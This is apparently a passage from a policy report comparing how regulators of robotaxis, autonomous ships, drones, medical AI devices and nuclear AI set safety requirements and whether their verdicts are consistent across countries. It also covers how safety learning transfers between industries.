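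The safety case must also cover requirements for the driving itself. The robotaxi must obey local traffic law, respond to relevant objects, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic and, after a collision, remain stationary unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The most ambitious requirement is that its driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable, since sensors get blocked and other people act unpredictably. The word "cause" narrows the requirement, because a robotaxi that a lorry hits from behind has presumably not caused the collision. But if a child runs out from between parked cars, two competent investigators could disagree about the cause, and the drafters acknowledged in a footnote that the analysis is complex.

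The authority audits the safety management system, evaluates the simulations and assesses the safety case. It may also run its own confirmatory tests. In the global version, each country decides whether to require these tests, so one authority might test the robotaxi on the road in Rotterdam for a week while another only reviews the documents.

**Data recording.** The robotaxi must carry a data storage system that records safety-related information about the automated driving and protects it from tampering. The system must store visual images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. The data must be retrievable through a standard interface, and the maker must provide instructions, so investigators in one country should be able to read a recording from a car approved in another.

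**In-service monitoring.** Once vehicles are carrying passengers, the company must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report serious events soon afterwards, and report periodically on wider trends. The reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance believes these would cover trivial cases, such as someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy or a car being towed because of one cracked sensor.

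A gap in the reporting requirements seems more serious. When the robotaxi can't continue, it must reach a "mitigated risk condition", normally by stopping. If it fails to reach that condition, the company must report the failure. In April, SAE International pointed out in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs that the regulation doesn't require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place, because it doesn't define an unsafe place. So if fog forces a robotaxi to stop and it does so across a tram line, the company might not have to report it, provided nobody is hurt. In July the drafters agreed that the second phase would revisit stopping places that could have contributed to a later collision.

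Consumer Reports wants any American version to require mileage as well, since crash counts mean little without it. The European Commission is also looking for warning signs of crashes. It tested two measures on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. The recordings are of human drivers, though, and an automated car may crash for reasons that following distance doesn't reveal.

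### Why the drafters avoided fixed tests

Japan's co-chair told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This is partly because nobody had the data to set such criteria. NHTSA had written, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for standards of automated driving performance "do not yet exist".

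The same rules must also cover slow shuttles, motorway lorries and robotaxis, and one manoeuvre on a test track would reveal little about all three. Warwick's Siddartha Khastgir praised the drafters for favouring no particular technology or use (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). A one-off test is also less useful once a vehicle's software is updated. Consumer Reports is wary of leaving too much to manufacturers, but accepts that continuing processes are needed to keep safety claims valid as a system changes.

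Safety cases also had a diplomatic advantage. Any manufacturer can write one, whereas a test that an authority witnesses before sale would not have fitted American self-certification. OICA's representative told the forum that the result bridged the two agreements and their different ways of certifying vehicles.

Fixed tests were possible for some manoeuvres, as the EU's formula for cars that cut in shows. The UN drafters had some values in square brackets in an annex table, but in June they replaced them with examples. They did settle a few figures, including a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallback stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It seems that nobody could have written a complete set of pass-or-fail tests, but that the drafters could have written more than they did.

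The Alliance argues that rules about process set no minimum level of safety, because so much depends on the people applying them. The Alliance and Consumer Reports, which rarely want the same thing from NHTSA, both complain that the human-driver standard has no objective measure. Consumer Reports wants criteria that a maker can certify against and NHTSA can enforce. The Alliance would rely for now on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which it calls more workable. That phrase is no easier to measure, and it doesn't mention a good driver, which is convenient for makers.

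### One text, two legal forms

The global version is Global Technical Regulation 26, under the 1998 agreement. It entered the agreement's registry on the day of the vote, but this did not authorise any vehicle to drive, because each country still has to decide whether to adopt the regulation.

The other version, UN Regulation 185, belongs to the 1958 agreement, so approvals under it are mutually recognised. It covers cars, buses and lorries, plus two classes of light vehicle that the motorcycle makers' association says its members don't yet automate. Its paragraphs are numbered differently, so the rule against causing collisions is 4.1.2.1 in the global version and 6.1.2.1 in Regulation 185. Regulation 185 also includes administrative procedures for applying for and granting approval.

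Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many members object, because the six-month period for objections began only with the United Nations notice of 30 July. The summary attached to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027. UN News reported on the day of the vote that the regulation should enter into force in roughly a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185. Reporters may have confused the wait for the notice, which took about five weeks, with the wait for the regulation to take effect.

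In early December 2026 Regulation 185 is therefore still a draft, and no authority can grant the Rotterdam company an approval under it. When authorities can start granting approvals, they may not yet have the guidance and interpretation document that the forum has commissioned for both regulations. It is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the requirements in the same way and to explain what evidence will be enough. Some countries wanted it finished early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their own consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The drafters worked through nearly 60 change requests in Brussels in July, and the forum could adopt the document in March 2027 at the earliest.

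### What countries are doing with the text

China's industry ministry is building on the global regulation by preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A Level 3 system drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no such person within its design limits. The standards will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users, to prevent misuse.

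China had announced this approach in January, before the vote, when its representative told the working party that the national regulation would follow the draft and add provisions suited to China's regulatory system. The 1998 agreement permits this. A foreign maker with a complete UN-style safety case could presumably reuse much of it in China, but would have to find out which extra requirements applied and produce more evidence for them.

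The United States voted for the text but is unlikely to turn it into law. Sidley considers it almost certain that NHTSA won't copy the regulation into American rules, because the text isn't objective enough for a federal safety standard. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on a list of possible chapters, including safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and testing methods. The comment period runs for a year, and NHTSA may extend it. The topics overlap heavily with the UN text, so American manufacturers may end up doing similar work, but the law would not require them to follow the guidance.

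NHTSA is separately changing the binding standards that hinder driverless designs. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a proposal to remove the requirement for manual brake controls without changing stopping distances.

As a compromise, the Alliance suggested that NHTSA require a safety case and audit it later, with no approval before sale. NHTSA could do this through rules about documents and reporting, which are separate from the safety standards and don't have to meet the same legal test of objectivity. The Alliance supported the global regulation despite its many objections, partly because it hopes American assessments will one day count abroad. One idea is for NHTSA to make a basic assessment of automated driving through its consumer rating programme. Countries in the 1958 agreement might then accept that assessment.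 Nobody has agreed to this, but it is close to the kind of exchange that advocates of shared principles have in mind.

Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals, and in January its representative welcomed the draft's recognition of this. The European Union and Britain both voted for the global version, and each has its own tests. The EU's rules contain several hard limits that the UN text lacks, so if the EU applies Regulation 185, it will have to decide how the two will apply together. Canada told the forum it was proud that the same technical requirements would serve both agreements, and industry representatives said regulatory work was also under way in Canada.

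### Disputes carried into the second phase

The forum's members knew the regulations were unfinished when they voted for them. The drafting group's second phase is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its terms of reference call for draft amendments by January 2029. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, described the regulations as the beginning of a framework, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

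Some newer cars use end-to-end AI, a single model that handles the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan submitted a paper on these models in October, noting that they can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But engineers have trouble seeing how such a model reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour, or finding the root cause of a crash.

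The last two problems matter for the UN rules because those rules depend on evidence that others can check and on learning from incidents. If a developer can't explain why its robotaxi hit a cyclist, it can show that the new version behaves better in the cases tried, but not that it has fixed the cause. The RAIN principles for nuclear robots would forbid this design outright. Japan proposes a slower process, in which the group would identify the issues, discuss whether they need special requirements, and then consider amendments.

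The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, an additional set of organisational processes covering training data, model development, changes and monitoring. It would avoid special tests for AI and repeat approval of a vehicle whenever its AI model changes, which makers would welcome. But authorities would have to trust a company's process when retraining may have invalidated the earlier evidence, so much would depend on how the company checks each new version.

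**Requirements and assessment.** Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 set requirements for the vehicle and the manufacturer, and section 8 describes how the authority assesses compliance. Britain compared the sections and found that some requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. In its paper, Britain asks whether to align section 8 with sections 6 and 7, simplify it, merge it into them, delete it or leave it unchanged.

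This point of drafting affects what an approval means. If the regulation sets a requirement for the robotaxi but gives no method of assessing whether it is met, the Dutch authority might devise a thorough check while another authority might accept the company's word, and their certificates would look the same.

**Handover to the user.** Some automated cars require a "fallback user", a person on board who must take over driving when the system signals. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC consider the handover rules not strict enough, and submitted a package of amendments in September and October.

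1. An early notice to get ready should not count as the start of the handover, which the existing text doesn't clearly define.
2. When the handover starts, the car should stop any film or game that it allowed only because it was driving itself.
3. It should warn the person with a light and with a sound or vibration, more insistently if the person doesn't respond.
4. It should give up control gradually as the person takes it, and take control back if the vehicle becomes unsafe.
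5. If time runs out and the person isn't properly engaged, the car should stop itself safely.

The group also has to define "suitably engaged". In May the drafters agreed on wording about looking at the area relevant to the driving task. Under the new proposal, attention to several relevant areas, such as the mirrors and the road ahead, would count, but the person would also have to be able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately. The Alliance had earlier complained that "awake" and "correctly seated" were also undefined. The FIA says responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

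**Remote support.** People in a control room may help a driverless robotaxi, but the regulations don't settle what to call them or what the vehicle may rely on them to do. A British paper separates four activities: disabling the automated system, observing a fleet, giving a vehicle information while it continues to drive itself, and driving it remotely. Britain proposes agreeing on the definitions before adding any requirements.

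If the Rotterdam robotaxi gets stuck behind a delivery lorry and requests advice, the third of these activities keeps the service running. It is harder to keep the service running safely when no advice comes, because the network has failed or fifty other cars are requesting it at once. Britain suggests that the group may need new requirements for how a vehicle behaves in that situation. A safety case that assumes a prompt human answer is incomplete unless it also covers what the vehicle does without one.

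Two other issues remain unresolved. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell one system to several carmakers without repeating every assessment. It is difficult to divide the requirements and legal responsibility between two companies that may not want to share information. Japan wants cars to show a lamp while they are driving themselves, and cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents supported making it visible from outside whether a car is driving itself.

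In May, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures raised the question of animal welfare, proposing to include animals in the definition of other road users. Other participants replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. The group postponed the decision.

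### How much is the same everywhere

The two regulations have harmonised what a manufacturer submits more than how authorities judge it. Authorities now share definitions and a structure for the safety case. A company that has no safety management system, or that hid the limits of its simulator, should fail under any authority that applies the rules faithfully. The principles therefore have some content, if the test is whether a realistic case would fail them.

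The regulations are less help in deciding cases where the paperwork is complete but the evidence is middling. Suppose the Rotterdam company shows that its robotaxi avoids more simulated collisions than a computer model of an attentive driver does. The draft guidance allows this reference-driver approach, as well as a behaviour-based approach, which judges how the vehicle drives. Neither is presumed to be better, and makers are asked to explain how they took account of national differences. An authority used to judging behaviour might find the collision figures excellent and still dislike how closely the car passes cyclists. The competent-and-careful standard would not require that authority to overlook the problem, or require another authority to consider it.

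The Alliance also found no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient, and described the result as an "infinite test space". An experienced assessor will stop testing at a reasonable point, but assessors in different countries will not necessarily stop at the same one. These differences matter a good deal because countries applying Regulation 185 have to accept each other's approvals. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also covered those receiving an approval, and Britain's representative replied that they covered only those granting one.

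Other countries may not readily accept even the audit of a company's safety management, which depends least on local roads. A proposal before the working party would make a single authority responsible for both the management certificate and the vehicle approval. Three industry associations warned in September that this would lead to two or three approvals of the same management system. For example, a company certified by the Dutch authority might need another audit before the German authority could approve its next model. The associations want authorities to be allowed to agree to use one another's certificates, and the second phase is due to consider mutual recognition of these systems.

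The forum has at least created a place to compare interpretations, a workshop on implementation that first met on 15 October. It has co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan, and its mandate runs until November 2028. Countries from both agreements can bring questions, share what they have learned and suggest amendments. The first meeting dealt mainly with appointments, and members were invited to send in questions. Braithwaite's nursing-home inspectors became consistent partly by discussing their judgements, and the workshop is the closest equivalent for vehicle authorities. It will be most useful if authorities bring the safety cases they rejected, because two authorities can agree on the text and discover only from a rejection that they interpret it differently.

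## Shared principles for ships, drones, medical devices and nuclear plants

Regulators of ships, drones, medical devices and nuclear plants have agreed on safety principles of their own. The UN rules for automated cars left open whether two competent authorities would reach the same verdict from the same file, and that question also applies to these four fields.

### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

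The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, after nearly a decade of negotiations and trials. The Code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument, so countries can try it before it becomes binding, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). A ship falls under the Code if software or people ashore do work that an onboard crew would otherwise do, even if some of the crew remain. It must also comply with existing treaties, above all the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS).

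The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, makes most decisions. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to a ship only where the flag state considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient.

The third part of the Code is goal-based. Each chapter sets a goal, functional requirements that serve it and, in many cases, the expected performance. For navigation, the goal is to provide for safe navigation. One functional requirement is that the system can take action under the international collision regulations. The expected performance includes changing course in time and avoiding one danger without creating another with "intolerable risk". The Code defines intolerable risk as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives an assessor little guidance.

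IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) calls the first two parts prescriptive, and some of their provisions are. For example, operators must keep logged data for at least 30 days, and simulation is not allowed to replace full-scale tests. But these parts also require designers to prevent "unintended bias" in software, and it is hard to say what would violate that requirement on a cargo ship.

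The benchmark is the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. This resembles the French test for railways, which compares a new system with an existing one, but the Code does not set a numerical threshold. The applicant agrees the evaluation criteria with the flag state and can choose among several methods of risk assessment. For a small autonomous container ship, one flag state might want an estimate of groundings per voyage to compare with the record of similar crewed ships. Another might accept an argument that each of the crew's tasks will be done at least as reliably by other means. Both states would be following the Code, but they could easily disagree about whether the ship meets the benchmark.

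A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control room on shore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, provided only one is responsible at any moment. The navigation system can't use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, and the master must have the means to intervene.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defined autonomous functions as needing no human intervention but also required people to oversee them and be ready to take over. The adopted text still has both provisions. The contradiction seems smaller than she suggests, because a person can supervise a machine without taking part in its decisions. How well this supervision works depends on how much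 the person has to watch. If a control room approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review the approval, and it decides how much of the risk assessment to repeat.

Certificates under the Code are tied to the flag state that issues them. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by DNV, a Norwegian company that inspects and classifies ships, explains that a control room needs certification from the flag state of each ship it operates. A room that runs ships under five flags would therefore need certificates from five governments, all examining the same screens and radio links. A ship's certificate lapses if the owner moves the ship to another flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when "fully satisfied" that the ship complies. Ordinary ships' certificates also lapse when they change flag, but the new flag state can check those ships against much more detailed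 rules.

Countries whose waters the ship enters also have a say. IMO urges them to facilitate its operation if they are satisfied that it meets the Code and any additional safety measures needed in their jurisdiction. For ordinary ships, SOLAS obliges a port to accept a valid certificate unless it has clear grounds for doubt, which is a form of mutual recognition. This rule will presumably cover autonomous ships too if IMO makes the Code binding under SOLAS. Friedman points out that a ship's systems might unintentionally gather information about a coastal state, and the ship could then lose its right of innocent passage through that state's waters.

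### The trial period and the binding version

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code through an "experience-building phase", in which countries report how they have used it. In May, the committee ran out of time to design this phase and left it to its December 2026 session. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry alliance, wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Other delegations warned against making the reporting too burdensome or ignoring the limited capacity of developing countries. There won't be much to report at first, since even Japan's national programme, one of the more ambitious, uses four ships and two control rooms in its current stage.

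IMO plans to adopt a mandatory Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, though several delegations thought 2036 more realistic. According to DNV, IMO can adopt the mandatory version before the trial phase ends, so some provisions could become binding before many ships have tested them.

The trial could show whether flag states interpret the goals differently. Orzechowski (2026) warns in *A Conceptual Framework for Regulating Autonomous Inland Shipping in Europe* that goal-based regulation can increase such differences, because each authority decides afterwards what counts as meeting the goal. Shared guidance can reduce these differences, but only if authorities apply it consistently. She recommends rules rather than goals for matters that need certainty in advance, such as certification and the reporting of safety data.

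IMO already uses a stronger remedy when regulating how bulk carriers and oil tankers are built. It sets the goals, private classification societies write the detailed rules, and IMO's auditors check those rules against the goals. DNV reports that the rules of fourteen societies passed the latest audit. No similar system exists for autonomous ships, but flag states may let the same societies issue certificates under the Code, so a handful of companies could interpret it for much of the world's fleet.

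### A common risk scale for drones

Drone regulators have come closer to making the same safety decisions. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from aviation authorities, developed their method, the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). Officials from Europe, the United States, China, Australia and elsewhere contributed to it, as did companies such as Wing and DJI. SORA covers flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but don't need the full certification that an airliner gets.

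JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) begins with numerical targets. A drone operation should cause fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. It should cause fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and no more than one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers separate them. JARUS chose these targets so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aviation does.

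Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone over a suburb, beyond the pilot's sight, at low altitude and in airspace without air traffic control. The drone is less than a metre across and flies at up to 25 metres a second.

1. **Ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the highest population density under its flight area, including a buffer. For this drone above fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, the class is 5 on a scale from 1 to 10.
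2. **Credits.** The drone is too light to break through a roof, so the company can subtract 1 for people sheltering indoors. It can subtract 2 more for a very effective parachute, if a competent third party has verified it. The final ground risk class is 2. Each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction, so the company is claiming to have made the risk about a thousand times smaller.
3. **Air risk.** The scale runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d. Low flight over a built-up area is class c, so the drone also needs a way of detecting and avoiding other aircraft that performs to a medium standard.
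4. **Assurance level.** A second table, which DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology* reproduces in part, combines the two classes. Ground class 2 and air class c give level IV on a scale from I to VI.
5. **Evidence.** The level determines how well the company must meet each of 17 safety objectives, on subjects such as design, maintenance and human error, and how firmly it must prove it. For low assurance, the company declares that it has met the objective. For medium assurance it supplies evidence, usually from tests or past operations, and for high assurance a competent third party checks the result.

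The parachute doesn't lower the assurance level in this airspace, because air class c requires at least level IV regardless of the ground risk. If the authority closed the airspace to other aircraft, the roofs and the parachute would lower the drone's required level from IV to I. Near a busy airport, the drone would need level VI however much the company reduced the risk to people on the ground.

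Two authorities with the same inputs should therefore arrive at the same level, but their inputs may differ. Each authority can designate its own population map, or use descriptions such as "suburban" instead of figures. Because SORA uses the densest part of the area, one crowded block on a very fine map might move the drone from ground class 5 to 6. JARUS tries to prevent this by suggesting map squares of at least 200 metres for flights up to 500 feet.

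Even copies of the table can differ. For a final ground class of 2 and air class b, DroneTalks shows level II, while a training calculator from the Civil Aviation Authority Norway shows level I. This may be an error or a difference between editions, but an operator would need to know which level is right before preparing the evidence.

### How countries adopt SORA

JARUS can only recommend SORA, and authorities may alter the method or require more. They may raise the air risk class if local traffic is heavier than the method assumes, accept additional safety measures, or ask for different evidence because of national conditions such as sensitive infrastructure. SORA does not cover privacy or damage to critical infrastructure, so countries that care about these have to assess them separately.

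The European Union and Britain have both made SORA an "acceptable means of compliance", which means that regulators accept it as satisfying the legal duty to assess risk. The British version dates from 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). Under *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority assumes that an application following the method meets the JARUS targets, but it is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the assumptions behind those targets.

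EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced the latest edition, SORA 2.5, in the European Union. One aim was more harmonised implementation, according to a statement quoted by the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. National authorities still manage the change. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) allowed new applications under the older edition until 31 March 2026. Norwegian permits last two years, so two companies could be flying similar drones in Norway in 2027 under different editions.

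The method makes it easier to use one country's approval in another. Under EU drone law, an operator with a permit from one member state can send it to the authority in another, along with any safety measures the operator has changed to suit the local airspace, terrain, population and climate. The second authority checks whether those changes are satisfactory and doesn't repeat the whole assessment. This is similar to the Warwick framework's division between a safety case for the machine and one for the place, and the EU procedure already has legal force.

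### Good machine learning practice in medical devices

Medical device regulators have agreed on principles for how developers build and test software that learns from data. In October 2021 the American FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members also include the European Union, Japan, China and Brazil, issued its own version in January 2025. The Forum kept ten principles and most of their substance, but gave more weight to the device's intended use. The first principle was originally about involving experts from different disciplines, and now begins with understanding that use.

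Neither version is binding. Each regulator applies the principles through its own law, and the effect differs from one principle to another.

One principle requires developers to keep training data independent of test data. If scans of the same patients appear in both sets, the program may simply have learned to recognise those patients, and any competent regulator should reject the results. Another principle requires the data to represent the intended patients. The same file could pass in Canada and fail in Japan even if both regulators apply this principle correctly, since the patients, the scanners and the way doctors use them may all differ.

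Other principles require tests under clinically relevant conditions and attention to how well the doctor and the program perform together. None sets a minimum for how many cancers the program must find, or a limit on how many healthy people it may send for further tests. Two regulators could therefore agree that a study was excellent but disagree about whether finding 90% of cancers was good enough.

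The three original regulators have since published more detailed principles on two subjects. In 2023 they published five principles for plans in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify a learned model and check the result. Such a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and suited to the device's whole life. In 2024 they added principles on transparency, which cover what users need to know about a device, when they need to know it and how to present it.

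Change plans also show how national law can make regulators act differently even when they agree on principles. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. A regulator without that power might be just as convinced by the same plan but still have to require a new application for each significant change. The Medical Device Single Audit Program doesn't remove this difference, because it leaves decisions about devices to each country.

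### Three nuclear regulators on AI

In September 2024 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper advises developers to build on established nuclear safety and security engineering, to plan how people and AI will work together, and to manage an AI system throughout its life. It also advises them to take more care when a failure would have worse consequences or the AI has more autonomy. The paper creates no legal requirements.

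This advice would help the regulators agree on priorities. A program that analyses a pump's vibration and suggests when to service it has little autonomy, and engineers can check its suggestions. All three regulators would surely require far stronger evidence for a program that controlled a reactor's cooling. But the paper has no equivalent of SORA's tables for converting consequences and autonomy into a required amount of evidence, so the regulators might disagree about programs that fall between these two.

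British and American regulators would also examine the file differently because their national laws differ. British inspectors would want the operator to show that it had made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. American officials rely more on detailed regulations and the terms of each plant's licence. Those regulations let an operator make changes that meet certain criteria without prior approval, so the first question might be whether the program needs approval.

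The RAIN principles for nuclear robots are much more specific than the joint paper, which is probably general because it covers every use of AI in the industry and had to suit three legal systems. Regulators also have few AI systems in important safety roles to learn from, so they have little basis for more precise principles.

### Why drone regulators would agree more often

| Sector | Who agreed | Legal force | Test of acceptable risk | Would two authorities reach the same verdict? |
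|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | IMO's member states | Voluntary, with a binding version planned for 2032 | As safe as a conventional ship, by criteria agreed with the flag state | In clear cases, but often not in close ones |
| Drones | Experts from many aviation authorities | A recommendation, which the EU and Britain accept as a way to comply | Numerical targets, built into tables | Usually on the level of evidence required, less reliably on whether the evidence is good enough |
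| Medical devices | Three regulators, then an international forum | Guidance | None in common | On basic faults in data and testing |
| Nuclear plants | Three regulators | Advice | None in common | On which uses of AI need the most care |

A common risk scale seems to help most. Authorities agree in advance how much evidence each level of risk requires, and if they disagree about a drone flight, they can trace the disagreement to a particular input, such as the population map. They still have to judge the evidence. One inspector may find the parachute tests convincing while another wants more, and the final ground risk class depends on who is right.

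Drone regulators also had an easier problem. SORA deals with only two kinds of harm, a drone killing someone on the ground and a drone colliding with an aircraft, and both depend largely on things people can measure. JARUS left out damage to infrastructure partly because countries differ in how seriously they take it. Medical device regulators can't simplify as much. A program that reads scans can harm one patient by missing a cancer and another by causing an unnecessary biopsy, and how bad each outcome is depends on the disease and the treatment available.

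Shipping also benefits from an existing global body, the IMO, which can bring nearly every maritime country into a negotiation, turn a voluntary text into binding law, and audit the detailed rules that others write. Its weakness is that shipowners choose which country to register in. A flag state that interprets "as safe as a conventional ship" generously may attract business, so equally competent authorities can have different incentives to review the same file strictly. Port inspections limit this problem, but an inspector has only a few hours on board, while the flag state may have spent years on the approval.

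Small groups can produce a text quickly and discuss real cases in detail. The three medical regulators published their principles more than three years before the larger forum did, and the three nuclear regulators already cooperate on reviews of new reactor designs. But the United States, Canada and Britain were likely to understand one another anyway, so their agreement is only weak evidence that China or Brazil would interpret the principles the same way.

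Medical regulators might still agree on a common scale for one narrow kind of program at a time. Software that reads mammograms would be a good candidate, because many countries already screen for breast cancer and count both the cancers they miss and the healthy women they recall. A small group could propose the scale and test it on a few old files before taking it to the international forum.

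## What safety learning can be transferred, and under what conditions

Two authorities can agree on how much evidence a product needs, as drone regulators largely do, and still disagree about whether evidence from one country is useful in another. This is partly because "safety learning" covers several different things. The fault that led Zoox to recall its software over heavy smoke helps distinguish four of them.

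- **Methods** are ways of working, such as writing down how much visibility a car needs and testing it at that limit.
- **Knowledge of hazards** is knowing what can go wrong. Thick smoke can blind a car's sensors.
- **Lessons from incidents** explain why something did go wrong, for instance why one company's software kept driving into the smoke.
- **Approval evidence** is the tests and records showing that a particular version of the software now stops in time.

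Methods, knowledge of hazards, lessons from incidents and approval evidence become harder to transfer in that order, because each depends on more facts about the machine and place it came from. A method needs only a similar problem. Knowledge of a hazard is useful wherever the same chain of events could happen. A lesson from an incident also requires somebody to have found the real cause and passed it on. Approval evidence holds only if the machine, its surroundings and the required level of safety are all close enough to the original. This order is only a tendency, since a laboratory test of a brake motor will transfer more easily than a muddled account of a crash.

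### Methods: from cars to aircraft and back

The car industry was the first in transport to make wide use of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. In 2020 the British Standards Institution published a vocabulary for describing the ODD of a road vehicle, and in 2024 it built on that vocabulary to produce one for aviation, according to a progress report by WMG. Aviation could borrow the idea of a structured list of conditions, but it had to write much of the list itself because road features such as lane markings and junctions are not relevant to aircraft.

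Shipping has not got as far. British specialists discussed the ODD with Japanese counterparts in Tokyo in March 2024 and took it to Singapore in April. Maritime engineers also needed the concept of an operational envelope, which combines the conditions a ship can handle with the division of work between people and machines. WMG, which itself promotes the idea, describes the result as "widespread adoption", but most of the shipping activities it lists are workshops. WMG had not yet started work on a standard maritime vocabulary.

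WMG says the people preparing Britain's detailed regulations and the UN rules drew on aviation for safety management and the checking of simulators. An airline's safety management system depends on the airline hearing about faults and controlling maintenance. A robotaxi operator can do the same with its own fleet, but a company that sells cars to private owners has much less control over what happens to the cars.

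Aviation authorities have long approved the simulators used to train airline pilots by comparing them with data from real flights. Car developers can use the same method, but they use simulators to test software rather than to train people. An error too slight for a trainee pilot to notice, such as one in how a wet coat reflects laser light, might affect a pedestrian detector. The car industry therefore has to decide for itself how closely a simulator must match reality.

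A safety method can transfer between industries even when its results don't. Railway and car engineers both adapted the "safety integrity levels" of the industrial standard IEC 61508. *Advancing safety in transport through automation* (2021), from the British engineering institution IET, warns that the definitions and values for a given level differ between applications. Treating a level 3 certificate from one industry as proof of level 3 in another could therefore be a serious mistake.

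### Hazards that exist in both places

Regulators in two countries can share knowledge of a hazard if the same causes could lead to the same harm in both. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) suggests sharing generic rare situations among all countries, but sharing triggers specific to a vehicle's setup only among similar setups. For example, a child running out from behind a parked van is a danger to every car, but a reflection that confuses one model of laser sensor matters only to companies using a similar sensor.

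Environments also differ. To describe how, let X be what the car senses and Y the correct response. P(X) is how often each situation arises, and P(Y | X) is how likely each response is to be correct in a given situation.

- If P(X) changes but P(Y | X) doesn't, the car meets familiar situations in different proportions. London may have more cyclists squeezing between buses, but each still needs the same care.
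- If P(Y | X) changes but P(X) doesn't, the same situation calls for a different response. At a red light in Phoenix, a car may usually turn right after stopping if the way is clear. In London it has to wait.

Ullrich and colleagues think that engineers can seldom tell exactly which kind of shift they face in a task as complex as driving, and that noticing a shift matters more than classifying it. The distinction is probably more useful to a regulator than to an engineer. If a country has more cyclists, the car needs more testing on a known hazard, but if the rule at red lights is different, some of what the car learned earlier is wrong there.

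Knowledge of hazards can also transfer between industries. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts. IET connects this with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots could not recover when automation failed. A car that relies on a passenger to take over has the same weakness, because someone who has had little to do must suddenly do something difficult. A robotaxi without controls avoids that problem, though the staff who support it remotely may face a similar one.

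Lessons about other hazards transfer less well. IET's comparison of the four modes of transport notes that a train, car or ship can respond to a major failure by stopping, while an aircraft has to land or ditch. Aviation experience is therefore of little use for hazards caused by stopping, such as a robotaxi blocking a tram line.

### Lessons from incidents

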